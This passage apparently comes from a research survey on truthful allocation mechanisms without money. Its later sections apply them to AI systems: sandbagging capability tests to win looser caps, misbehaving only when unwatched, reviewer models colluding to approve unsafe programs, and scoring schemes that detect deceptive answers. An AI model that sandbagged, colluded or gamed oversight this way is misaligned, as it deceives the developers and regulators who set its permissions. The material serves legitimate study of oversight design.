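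Suppose a task would take Ash's machine 1 hour, Birch's 2 and Cedar's 4. The operator picks a machine at random, with chances inversely proportional to the declared times. If all three owners declare truthfully, the chances are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so each owner expects to lose 4/7 of an hour, or about 0.57 hours. If Ash declares 2 hours instead, the chance that Ash's machine gets the task falls to 40%. Ash's expected loss would fall to 0.4 hours if the machine could still finish in 1 hour, but a binding declaration makes it spend the full 2 hours, which raises the expected loss to 0.8 hours.

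Koutsoupias shows that a rule of this kind is truthful exactly when two conditions hold as a machine's declared time rises:

- its chance of getting the task never rises, so it cannot avoid work by claiming to be fast;
- its chance multiplied by the declared time never falls, so it cannot avoid work by claiming to be slow.

Keeping reports truthful makes the task take longer on average, because slow machines sometimes get it. In the example, the expected time is 1.71 hours, although Ash could always do the task in 1. Koutsoupias's better rule lowers the expected time to 1.54 hours. With *n* machines, the expected time under this rule is never more than (*n* + 1)/2 times the fastest machine's time, and no truthful rule has a better guarantee.

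An operator that cares only about the result may do better by tolerating lies. *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou, 2018) keeps the binding declarations but uses a rule under which owners can gain by lying. With a single task, even in the worst equilibrium where no owner randomises, the task takes almost no longer than it would on the fastest machine.

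### Monitoring memory and running time

Applicants for computing time want more of the resource, so a binding declaration has to burden them in some other way. In *Mechanisms with Monitoring for Truthful RAM Allocation*, Kovács, Meyer and Ventre use delay as that burden. Several programs share a computer's memory, and each programmer privately knows how much faster their program would run with more of it. The operator wants the last program to finish as early as possible.

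Each programmer reports a running time for every possible amount of memory. If a program finishes before its reported time, the operator can hold back the results until that time has passed. If it runs past its reported time, the operator can stop it.

These two checks are enough when the operator already knows the possible running times and only the amount of memory needed to reach them is private. Suppose a program takes 1 hour with at least 40 gigabytes of memory and 10 hours with less. Overstating this need as 60 gigabytes makes the request harder to fit. If the program then gets 50, it finishes in 1 hour, but the operator treats it as slow and holds its results for 10 hours. Kovács and colleagues prove that the operator can choose the best allocation in such cases without giving anyone a reason to lie.

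The checks fail when the running times are private too. Suppose Ash and Birch share 100 gigabytes, and each of their programs takes 1 hour with at least 60 gigabytes. With less, Ash's takes 10 hours and Birch's takes 2 hours. The operator should give 60 gigabytes to Ash, so that both programs finish within 2 hours.

Birch can falsely claim that its program would take 100 hours with less memory. An operator that believed this would give Birch the 60 gigabytes, and the program would then finish in exactly 1 hour, as reported. The operator could not detect the lie from the record, because nobody observes how long the program would have taken with less memory.

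A truthful rule therefore has to ignore Birch's claim even when it is true. If Birch's program really does take 100 hours with less memory, the last program finishes after 100 hours instead of 10. The same argument works with any numbers, so no truthful rule that relies only on these checks can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best.

Kovács and colleagues solve this by adding waiting times. Suppose the operator divides the memory into blocks of 40 and 60 gigabytes. It gives the smaller block to the program that reports the shorter running time with 40 gigabytes. The other gets the larger block, but may have to wait before starting so that it finishes no earlier than the first.

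| Birch's claim for the smaller block | Who gets the larger block | When Ash finishes | When Birch finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (true) | Ash, after waiting 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 100 hours | Birch, after waiting 9 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Birch now loses 8 hours by lying. The waiting doesn't make the last program finish any later, because a program with a larger block waits only until one with a smaller block is done.

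This version requires the operator to fix the block sizes in advance. If the operator chooses them from the reports, a programmer can gain by exaggerating to change the sizes. Kovács and colleagues restore the incentive to report truthfully by making every program with more than the minimum amount of memory finish no earlier than the slowest one. This is harsher, since a program that could finish in minutes might have to wait for days.

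### Paying to check a claim

Some claims about need cannot be checked against existing records. An operator might have to read an applicant's code or interview its engineers, and it will not want to do this for every request. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out when a check is worthwhile. In their model, an operator has one item to give, and every applicant wants it. Each applicant privately knows how much the operator would gain by choosing it, and a check reveals this perfectly.

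Suppose the item is one week on an entire cluster, and the operator wants as much of the capacity as possible to go to work that needs it. Ash, Birch and Cedar each need some fraction of the cluster, and the operator considers every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. For the operator, making a check is as bad as leaving 2% of the cluster idle for the week.

The best rule names one applicant, say Ash, as the favoured agent, and works as follows:

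1. If Birch and Cedar both report needs below a cutoff, Ash gets the week and the operator checks nobody.
2. Otherwise, the operator checks whoever reported the largest need, which may be Ash.
3. If the report is true, that applicant gets the week. If it is false, someone else does.

At the cutoff, the operator is indifferent between giving Ash the week unchecked and paying for a check. When every fraction is equally likely, the cutoff is the square root of twice the cost of a check, or 0.20 here. If Ash reports 0.5, Birch 0.7 and Cedar 0.4, the operator checks Birch. If Birch reports 0.15 and Cedar 0.10, Ash gets the week whatever it reported.

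Nobody gains by lying under this rule. Birch and Cedar can win only after a check. Ash can win without one, but only when the other two report low needs, and its own report has no effect on that.

The rule matters most when checks are expensive. The table gives the average share of the cluster allocated to work that needs it, minus the cost of any check.

| Cost of a check | Draw lots, never check | Always check the largest claim | Favour one applicant | How often the favoured-agent rule avoids a check |
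|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 4% |
| 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.570 | 0.602 | 36% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.510 | 80% |

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average, however many rounds of questions and checks it includes. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) give a simpler proof in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* and also show that the operator would gain nothing by using a weaker rule, under which honesty is best only on average over the others' reports.

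If applicants differ, the operator should favour one that is expensive to check, likely to have a large need, or predictable. The model treats the cost of a check as fixed, but in practice an applicant that wanted to be the favoured agent would have a reason to keep poor records, which could make it more expensive to check.

### What is left to hide when sizes are public

In the five-applicant example, the operator could admit four applicants instead of three if checks revealed every applicant's need.

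Applicants might still lie about which machines they can use. *Truthful Assignment without Money* (Dughmi and Ghosh, 2010) assumes that the size of each job and its value on each machine are public, but only the job's owner knows which machines are compatible with it.

In the simplest case, each machine takes one job and every job is worth the same. Assigning as many jobs as possible, with ties broken by an order fixed in advance, is then both optimal and truthful. Suppose an owner whose job would be left out under an honest report could get it onto a compatible machine by lying. Both the original assignment and the new one would have been possible under either report, so the operator would have chosen the same one both times.

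When a job's value depends on which machine runs it, a truthful rule can lose much of the total value. Suppose there is one fast machine and one slow one, and Ash and Birch each have a job worth 11 on the fast machine and 10 on the slow one. The operator has to give one of them, say Birch, the slow machine. If Birch could get the fast machine by falsely claiming that its job doesn't run on the slow one, it would. A truthful rule must therefore refuse Birch the fast machine even when the claim is true. In that case Birch's job doesn't run and the total value is 11, whereas giving Birch the fast machine and Ash the slow one would have produced 21.

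Dughmi and Ghosh use this example, with the two values brought closer together, to prove that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half of the maximum total value. A simple rule guarantees half by going through all pairs of jobs and machines from most to least valuable and making each assignment that is still possible. A randomized truthful rule might guarantee more than half, but none can guarantee more than about 91%.

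When a job's size and value both vary from machine to machine, Dughmi and Ghosh's guarantee gets weaker as the number of jobs grows. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014), in *Truthful Generalized Assignments via Stable Matching*, found a guarantee for the same setting that stays equally strong however many jobs there are.

Dughmi and Ghosh also comment on the case where only owners know the sizes of their jobs. If a job has no value unless it fits completely, owners have no reason to lie about its size under any of the paper's rules. If fitting part of a job gives part of its value, no truthful rule can guarantee a reasonable share of the maximum, even with lotteries. It matters whether a smaller slot is worthless for the same reason as in the admission rule.

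### Hidden and invented projects

An operator may be able to verify the size and value of every project on its list without knowing whether the list is complete or every project is real. In *Selfish Knapsack*, Feigenbaum and Johnson (2017) consider applicants that leave out real projects or add fake ones, such as research proposals that nobody intends to pursue.

Suppose a cluster has 100 GPUs. Ash has a project worth 100 that needs all of them, and Birch has one worth 75 that needs 50. An operator that maximises total value picks Ash's project. If Birch reports a fake second project identical to its first, the two together appear to be worth 150, and the operator picks them both. Birch gains 75, and half the cluster is reserved for a project that doesn't exist.

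Ash can also gain by leaving out a project. Suppose Ash has another real project, worth 75, that needs 50 GPUs. The operator would run it alongside Birch's for a total value of 150. If Ash doesn't mention it, the operator runs Ash's large project instead, and Ash gets 100 rather than 75.

Feigenbaum and Johnson propose tossing a coin to choose between two rules. One adds projects in order of value per GPU and stops at the first that doesn't fit. The other runs only the most valuable project. Adding a fake project never helps an applicant under either rule, and the expected value is at least half the maximum, which is the best any truthful rule can guarantee against fakes. The first rule has to stop at a project that doesn't fit because, if it skipped that project and tried the next, Birch could use a fake to crowd out Ash's large project and make room for its own.

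Under this rule, applicants can still gain by leaving out real projects, but doing so never hurts the other applicants. Feigenbaum and Johnson show that the value in equilibrium is at least half of the maximum.

A record of use can help the operator identify fake projects, which neither the coin toss nor a check of the proposals can do. GPUs reserved for a project that does not exist stay idle unless the applicant finds something else to run on them.

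### How often to audit

Suppose the operator audits a random share of the admitted applicants and bans anyone it catches. Let *g* be what an applicant gains by overstating its need, *V* the value of its access in later rounds, and *p* the probability that the operator catches a lie. An honest applicant keeps *V*. A liar gets *g* + *V* if it escapes, and nothing if the operator catches it and takes back the gain. Honesty is at least as good when

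*V* ≥ (1 − *p*) × (*g* + *V*),

which is the same as *p* × (*g* + *V*) ≥ *g*. With *g* = 1 and *V* = 9, the operator has to catch at least 10% of lies.

This condition assumes that a caught applicant loses both *g* and *V*. But the record of use is complete only after the job has run, and by then the applicant may already have the job's results. If the applicant keeps them, the condition becomes *p* × *V* ≥ *g*.

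| Value of later access, when lying gains 1 | Lies to catch if the applicant loses the gain | Lies to catch if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% |

Which condition applies matters little for a company that expects to apply for years, but it is decisive for a startup that will never apply again, so the operator has to withhold the results until the audit is over. The same is true of an agent that can return under a new name. If a new account costs it only 2, *V* is in effect 2, and the required rate rises from 10% to 33%.

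The probability of catching a lie, *p*, is lower than the share of applicants audited if audits are unreliable. If an audit detects a lie only half the time, the operator has to audit 20% of applicants to catch 10% of lies. The operator also has to avoid banning honest applicants whose jobs turned out smaller than planned.

When an operator cannot raise *p* or *V*, it can reduce *g*. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone whose claim is above a threshold, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist. Claims far above the threshold then have no better chance than claims just above it, and claims below it still have some chance, so applicants gain less by exaggerating.

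### Burning capacity to match a claim

All of these audits compare a claim with a record of use, but an applicant can use more than it needs. An audit can easily catch an applicant that needs 20 GPUs, asks for 45 and leaves 25 idle. But if the applicant runs pointless calculations on those 25, the record will match its request exactly.

The audit rate then no longer matters, because audits don't detect the overstatement. The applicant gains by overstating whenever *g* exceeds the cost of producing the false record. On a free cluster this cost may be close to zero, since the applicant pays for neither the GPUs nor the electricity, and a coding agent could write a program to produce the record in seconds. Auditing may even make things worse, because without it the applicant might have released the spare GPUs to someone else.

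Much of this waste would be hard to recognise, because an agent that makes a thousand attempts at a problem when a hundred would do is still using its GPUs for the stated purpose. Even a perfect record shows only what happened with the amount granted. Need is the smallest amount that would have been enough, so, like Birch's running time with less memory, it depends on what would have happened with a different amount.

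The most direct way to check a stated need is for the operator to run a sample of jobs with fewer GPUs and see whether they still work. This takes little compute when the need is for memory, because a model that doesn't fit will usually fail at once, but it takes a lot for a training run that lasts a month. An applicant could also defeat the test by writing its program to refuse to start on fewer than 45 GPUs, much as a model might deliberately fail a test of its abilities. The operator can look for this by comparing similar jobs. If a hundred copies of a system run the same task on 20 GPUs and another copy insists on 45, the operator has reason to question that request.

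Another option is to partly refund applicants for capacity they return unused, so that they lose less by returning it than by wasting it. Suppose applicants have a fixed budget of credits, each GPU costs 1 credit, and the operator refunds 0.8 credits for each GPU returned unused. An applicant that requests 25 GPUs too many loses 5 credits if it returns them and 25 if it wastes them, but would have lost none by requesting only what it needed. The refund has to be less than the price, or applicants could reserve extra capacity just in case and lose nothing. This works only for applicants that will need their credits later.

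Waiting times do not depend on later rounds. Under Kovács and colleagues' rule, a program with a larger block of memory may have to wait whether or not it uses the whole block, so filling the block with pointless work doesn't shorten the wait.

The operator can also choose a rule that never rewards a larger claim. Under Kang and colleagues' admission rule, a winner's slot depends only on the other applicants' requests. So an applicant that needs 0.10 and receives 0.295 doesn't have to justify the excess, and the operator should let it release the part it doesn't need.

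A record of use also lets the operator apply the small penalty that discourages requests of zero under that rule, by imposing it on any slot that stays completely idle. An applicant whose slot is too small to use could avoid the penalty by running pointless work, but that takes some effort and brings no other benefit. A burden this small would not deter an applicant that gains a great deal from a larger slot.

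## Theory: reports of capability by an AI system

An operator can see how much memory a job used, but cannot tell from a low test score alone whether an AI system was unable to do better or chose not to. Bergemann and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a system reports its capabilities and a designer, such as its developer, then decides what it is allowed to do.

### What a system can claim

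In this model, a system's type is a complete description of what it wants and what it can do. Its preferences rank the possible results, and its capabilities are the actions it can carry out and the information it can gather. The system knows its own type, while the designer knows only which types are likely. They interact in four steps:

1. The system reports a type.
2. The designer's mechanism recommends an action for every situation that might arise and attaches a reward to each possible action. An infinitely negative reward amounts to a ban.
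3. The system learns more about the situation it is in.
4. The system acts, and receives the reward on top of whatever benefit the action brings it.

Bergemann and colleagues count evaluation scores, track records and behaviour during training as reports, along with statements, because a designer can make later permissions depend on any of these.

A system that can solve a hard problem can imitate one that can't by failing on purpose, but a system that can't solve it has no way to pass. Imitation is one-sided in this way only when claims are tested, since any system can say that it is 99% confident.

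The designer needs the system to obey as well as report honestly, because the system acts after it reports. A strong system might pose as a weak one, receive permissions that would be safe for a weak system to have, and then use them in a way that no weak system could. The mechanism therefore has to make reporting honestly and then obeying better for the system than any combination of a false report and a disobedient action.

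Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle holds here, with the system following recommendations as well as reporting honestly. Given any mechanism, one can work out how each type would behave under it. In a new mechanism, the system reports its type and is told to behave as that type would have under the old one. If a system could gain by claiming to be another type under the new mechanism, it could have gained by pretending to be that other type under the old one. This step works because a system that can pass for a weaker one can also pass for anything the weaker one could, which meets Green and Laffont's condition.

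An AI system may behave strategically because it recognises a test and anticipates the consequences of its score. Selection can produce the same behaviour in a system that does not understand its situation. If developers retrain every system they catch misbehaving, the systems that remain will include those that misbehave only when nobody is watching. Researchers have observed AI models sandbagging in evaluations.

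### The best cap for a known system

In the sandbagging example, a system chooses an action, which is a number such as the size of a purchase. The right number, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system observes θ before acting, but the designer never does. The designer's target for the action is θ, while the system's target is θ + *b*, where *b* is the system's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and its target. A system of capability *c* cannot take any action above *c*, perhaps because larger purchases involve contracts that it can't handle.

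The designer can also impose a cap. The system then chooses the lowest of θ + *b*, its capability and the cap.

A cap prevents some overspending, but it also blocks large purchases that are justified. Suppose the cap is *a*. Raising it slightly changes the action only when the system wants more than *a*, which happens when θ is above *a* − *b*. In those cases θ averages (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. The designer gains from a higher cap as long as this average is above *a*, which is true when *a* is below 1 − *b*. A system that could take any action up to 1 should therefore have a cap of 1 − *b*. Since no system can go beyond *c* anyway, the ideal cap is

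the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*.

This derivation assumes that the bias is no larger than 0.5 or the system's capability, as Bergemann and colleagues do.

### Why caps must not fall as capability rises

Now suppose the designer doesn't know a system's capability or bias, but does know the function *b*(*c*) that gives the bias of a system with capability *c*. The designer announces a schedule that sets a cap for each capability a system might demonstrate.

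The schedule is truthful exactly when the cap never falls as capability rises. Then a system that poses as a weaker one gets a cap no higher than it would get by reporting honestly, so it gains nothing. If the cap falls anywhere, some system can get a higher cap by posing as a weaker one, and it can use all the extra freedom because it can do everything the weaker system can.

The table shows two cases, each with a weaker and a stronger system.

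| Case | System | Capability | Bias | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rises with capability | Weaker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| | Stronger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias falls with capability | Weaker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | Stronger | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When bias rises with capability, the stronger system gains by posing as the weaker one. Its average loss is 0.333 under its own cap of 0.5 and 0.243 under the weaker system's cap of 0.6. The designer therefore cannot give each system its ideal cap. If the two kinds are equally common, the best choice is to cap both at 0.6. If four out of five systems are the stronger kind, the best common cap is about 0.55, which takes some useful freedom away from the weaker system.

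When bias falls with capability, the stronger system would lose by sandbagging, since its cap would drop from 0.9 to 0.6. The weaker system has no reason to lie either, because it cannot take any action above 0.6.

In other cases only the test stops the weaker system from lying. If it had a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.4, its ideal cap would be 0.6. By posing as the stronger system, it could get a cap of 0.9 and take actions up to 0.8. It would gain from this, but it can't pass the stronger system's test.

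### Three patterns of bias

Bergemann and colleagues work out the best truthful schedule for every pattern of bias.

If bias never rises with capability, 1 − *b*(*c*) never falls as capability *c* rises, so the ideal cap never falls either. The designer can then give every system its ideal cap and do as well as if it knew each system's capability. Bias might follow this pattern if more capable systems tend to adopt human values.

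If bias never falls with capability, testing is useless. The designer does equally well by setting the same cap for everyone without testing anybody. It needs no cap at all if even the strongest system's bias is small enough for its ideal cap to equal its capability. Otherwise the best common cap, *a*, satisfies

*a* = 1 − √(average of *b*² among systems with capability above *a*).

For example, suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and bias is 0.4*c* − 0.1. The ideal cap rises with capability to about 0.79, then falls to 0.70 for the strongest systems. The best common cap, about 0.75, is too strict for systems with a capability of 0.79 and too loose for the strongest.

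Bias may also rise and then fall. In one pattern that Bergemann and colleagues plot, it climbs from 0.08 at a capability of 0.5 to 0.48 at 0.75, then returns to 0.08 at 1. As capability increases, the ideal cap rises to about 0.62, falls to 0.52, and then rises to 0.92. If capabilities are again spread evenly, the best truthful schedule removes this dip by giving every system with a capability between about 0.57 and 0.84 a cap of 0.57. Stronger systems get their ideal caps. Testing has some value here because the strongest systems can prove they are past the range where bias is worst.

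These results depend on how well the designer knows *b*(*c*), which the model offers no way to discover. They also cover only rules that cap actions. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated sets of permitted actions can sometimes do better, though simple caps came close to the best in their simulations.

A test of capability helps the designer only because capability is evidence of bias. Asking about bias directly works less well, because a system can claim any aims, whatever its real ones are. Bergemann and colleagues consider systems that can all take any action and differ only in bias. If no bias is too large, a single cap for all systems does at least as well as any menu of permissions, and the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, the best cap is about 0.78.

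The designer must also keep its promises. When both systems are capped at 0.6, the stronger one gets 0.6 whether it is honest or not. But once it has shown a capability of 1, the designer would prefer to cut its cap to 0.5. If there is any chance of that, the system does better to sandbag. Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer might revise its rules after seeing how a system acts, and that their static model leaves this out. An economist's commentary on the paper, Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, applies the same criticism to developers' current practice of evaluating a system once and then deploying it.

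### Why a low claim wins a usable slot

Under Kang and colleagues' admission rule, an applicant that gets in only by understating its need receives a slot too small to use. A system that understates its capability usually faces no such penalty, because it can still do easier tasks. If an operator gives systems that seem weak lightly supervised access, a strong system that fails a capability test on purpose can make full use of that access.

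| Lie | Report of need | Report of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim less than the truth | May win a slot, but one too small to use | Usually wins a usable slot |
| Claim more than the truth | Cannot enlarge the slot and may lose it | Impossible if the claim must pass a test |

Suppose all slots are identical, and let *p*(*r*) be a system's chance of getting a slot when it demonstrates capability *r*. As in the proof that identical slots reveal nothing, the value of a slot cancels out. But a system of capability *c* can imitate only weaker ones, so honesty requires only that *p*(*c*) ≥ *p*(*r*) for every *r* ≤ *c*, meaning that the chance of a slot never falls as demonstrated capability rises.

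Competition that favours the least capable system therefore rewards sandbagging. Suppose a regulator has one slot for unrestricted deployment and gives it to whichever of three systems scores lowest, because it considers weak systems safer. Their true capabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The strongest can score 0.3 and win, but the other two can respond by scoring even lower. All three end up scoring zero, so the regulator has to choose among systems it can't tell apart.

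If the slot goes to the highest score instead, the system with a capability of 0.9 wins by scoring 0.9, which neither rival can match. It would also win with a score of 0.8, but it gains nothing by holding back and might lose to a rival stronger than it expected.

An operator can restore the missing penalty by matching the slot to the claimed capability. If a system that scores 0.4 receives only work of that difficulty, a more capable system that sandbags to 0.4 gives up harder work. This schedule of caps, which rises with capability, deters sandbagging only if the system wants the harder work. It also gives the most capable systems the most freedom, the opposite of what a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities wants.

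### When systems volunteer proof

A well-known argument in economics, from separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, is that people tend to disclose evidence they can withhold but not forge. As *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes their set-up, the informed party cannot lie but need not tell the whole truth.

Suppose AI systems have capability levels from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can take a test that proves its level. An operator gives each system an amount of work that matches its expected level, and each system acts to get as much work as it can. If none takes the test, the operator treats them all as level 3. Systems at levels 4 and 5 can then get more work by taking it. The remaining untested systems average 2, so those at level 3 also gain by taking the test. That lowers the average to 1.5, and systems at level 2 then gain by taking it too. Only level 1 systems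 remain untested, so the operator can infer their level. This process is called unravelling.

Unravelling can reveal capability only when systems benefit from looking strong. A system can pass a test to prove that it is at least level 3, and a sceptical operator will assume that it is exactly level 3. If the operator restricts strong systems, however, every system benefits from looking weak. Unravelling would then have to start with a level 1 system proving that it is no stronger than level 1. No test can prove this, because a level 5 system can deliberately fail the same test. All the systems can therefore stay silent, and the operator learns nothing about their capability.

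Even when systems want to look strong, unravelling can stop early. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that earlier work commonly finds that unravelling fails if the other side is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Suppose half the systems at each level have never had access to the test. A system at level 1 or 2 that has access can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't. Silent systems average about level 2.6, so those with access will take the test if they are at level 3 or above, but not if they are at level 1 or 2.

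A test may also be expensive or reveal methods that a developer wants to keep secret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models many such obstacles together, treating each as a private cost of disclosure. In the example, a system at level 2 will not accept a cost greater than one level's worth of work to avoid being mistaken for level 1.

The argument also needs an operator that draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with people in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. An operator that makes the same mistake lets weak systems benefit from silence.

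### Paying for a higher score

In the sandbagging example, the condition that caps must not fall applies because the designer can only permit or forbid actions. It no longer applies if the designer can also assign points that the system values. In the first case, the stronger system reduced its loss by 0.09 by posing as the weaker one. A bonus of 0.1 for demonstrating a capability of 1 outweighs that gain, and the weaker system cannot claim it. The designer can then give both systems their ideal caps.

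A general theorem by Bergemann and colleagues implies that bonuses can support any schedule of caps when capability puts systems in a strict order. The obstacle to honest reporting is a loop in which each type can pass for the next and the last can pass for the first. If the gains from lying around such a loop add up to more than zero, no set of bonuses can remove them all, because raising the bonus for one report makes that report more tempting to the type before it. No loop can form if systems can pass only for weaker ones, because the weakest type in the loop would have to pass for a stronger one.

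### Scoring systems against each other

With several systems, the designer can use what each one knows about the others. Suppose two AI systems review a program before its release. Half of all programs are safe, and neither reviewer finds a flaw in those. In each unsafe program, exactly one reviewer finds a flaw, and the two are equally likely to find it. Each reviewer gets a private benefit of 1 from approving the program. The designer wants both reviewers to approve safe programs and reject unsafe ones.

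If a reviewer finds no flaw, the chance that the other also found none is 2/3. If it does find a flaw, it is certain that the other found none. The designer can treat each report as a forecast of what the other reviewer will report, and score the forecast as follows:

2 × (forecast probability of the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared forecast probabilities).

| Report | Score if the other reports no flaw | Score if the other reports a flaw |
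|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that found no flaw expects 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for lying. A reviewer that found a flaw gets 1 for saying so and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer then subtracts whatever the reviewer gains from approving, so that this gain no longer matters, and bans every action except the recommended one.

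Bergemann and colleagues prove that a mechanism of this kind can bring about any plan the systems can carry out, even if any type can imitate any other. For this to work, no two types can hold the same beliefs about their peers, and the designer must know what each type believes. The method can also reveal capability. If two systems had similar training, a strong one will expect its peer to be strong too. If it poses as weak, the mechanism scores it on a weak system's forecast, and it loses points on average. But if a system's capability doesn't affect what it expects of its peers, strong and weak systems make the same forecast, and the score can't distinguish them.

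The designer may have to multiply the score by a very large number. It must be at least *M*/δ, where *M* is the largest difference between two types' benefits from the same result, and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' forecasts. Suppose *M* is 1 and two types disagree by only one percentage point about which of two reports a peer will make. Then δ is 0.0002 and the multiplier has to be at least 5,000. The theorem therefore needs rewards that are free and unlimited in size. A larger reward helps only if the system cares about it proportionally more.

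In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a version that doesn't require the designer to know anyone's beliefs. A separate language model, the expert, predicts one system's answer with and without seeing another's. The system whose answer the expert saw earns points according to how much that answer improved the prediction. Qiu et al. trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The scores also helped to identify deceptive models more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas a language model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

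The results show that a weak model can help detect false answers from a strong one. But Qiu and colleagues told the models to deceive, so the experiments did not test systems that were trying to game the score. Their theorems also cover only a system that lies alone.

### Collusion

In the review example, an honest reviewer scores 2/3 on average. If both reviewers agree to always report no flaw, each scores 7/9 every time, and the designer approves every unsafe program. Multiplying the score does not help, because it also increases the reward for colluding. Each reviewer would have an incentive to break the agreement, since it could score 1 by reporting a flaw while the other reported none. Two copies of one model under a single owner could keep the agreement more easily than two rivals.

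In other schemes, colluders have no reason to break their agreement. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of customers who review a plumber. A customer earns $1.54 for a good review that matches another customer's, and $2.62 for a bad review that matches. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but if everyone always reports bad work, they each earn $2.62, and nobody gains by being the only honest one. The paper improves on this scheme by comparing each review with at least four others and paying more when all but one of them match. It calls it clearly impossible for any such design to help when one agent controls all the identities.

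Colluders can also agree to swap their reports, for example by saying "flaw" whenever they mean "no flaw". Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that a large class of mechanisms that lack information about how likely each observation is can never reward honesty strictly more than every such swap.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how large a group can be before its members gain by lying together. An operator could use this limit if it knew which systems could coordinate. Bergemann and colleagues require only that honesty be one possible equilibrium, and leave preventing collusion to future work.

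### Rewards that depend on disagreement

A designer can also make each system's reward depend on what another system does. Bergemann and colleagues consider two systems that each observe θ and choose an action. The designer wants both actions to equal θ. The designer doesn't know either system's bias, but knows a formula that links the two biases and implies they are in opposite directions.

In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite. The rewards in the paper then reduce to a penalty of

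½ × (1/η − 1) × (difference between the actions)²,

where η is a small positive number that the designer chooses. Suppose the biases are 0.3 and −0.3. Without the penalty, the systems choose θ + 0.3 and θ − 0.3. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference, and they choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. Each system gives up most of what it wanted in order to stay close to the other, and since they pull equally hard, they meet near θ.

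When the biases are not equal and opposite, a plain penalty could bring the systems together at the wrong point. Bergemann and colleagues' full formula corrects for this by using the remaining disagreement to cancel each system's bias. The disagreement reveals the size of each bias because, in equilibrium, the difference between the actions is exactly η times the difference between the biases. Each pair of biases has only one Nash equilibrium, and its error shrinks towards zero as η does.

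These rewards must also be free and unlimited. With η = 0.01 in the simple case, the errors fall to 0.003, but the penalty rises to 49.5 times the squared difference.

The assumption of opposite biases is harder to meet, because two copies of one model are likely to have the same bias. If that bias is 0.3, both choose θ + 0.3, and neither receives a penalty because their choices match.

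## Experiments: whether language models tell the truth when truth is the best choice

Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is a participant's best choice, but the participant may not notice this. For example, the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospital training posts uses a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each graduate ranks the training programmes and applies to the first on the list. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. Being rejected by one programme never hurts a graduate's chances at the next, so an honest ranking is always best.

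Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 medical students who had just submitted their real residency rankings. The students played a small version of the same procedure with five imaginary programmes, each offering a gift card of a different value. They could do no better than rank the programmes by card value, but 23.3% ranked them differently. These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. The gap arose partly because students with low test scores, which the experimenters assigned at random, both earned less and misreported more often.

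Most researchers attribute such mistakes to confusion. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) instead models them as deliberate choices by loss-averse students. A student who dreads missing out on their first choice might avoid ranking a popular school first. A clearer rule would help a confused student but not necessarily a loss-averse one. The paper also cites a 2017 experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, in which most mistakes disappeared when participants took turns choosing from what was left instead of submitting a ranking.

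### When honesty is obviously best

Li's explanation was that some strategy-proof rules make it much easier to see why honesty is the best choice. Suppose a bidder values an item at $30 in a second-price auction. Bidding $40 is never better than bidding $30, but to see this, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. If it compares only the worst outcome of bidding $30 (losing and gaining nothing) with the best outcome of bidding $40 (gaining $30 because nobody else bids), the higher bid seems attractive.

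An ascending clock auction removes the need for that comparison. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder chooses whether to stay or leave. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. If our bidder leaves at $20, it is certain to get nothing, and it cannot do worse than that by staying and planning to leave at $30. Above $30, it can no longer gain by staying.

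A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing. The clock auction meets this condition and the sealed-bid auction does not, although bidders who play correctly get the same result in both.

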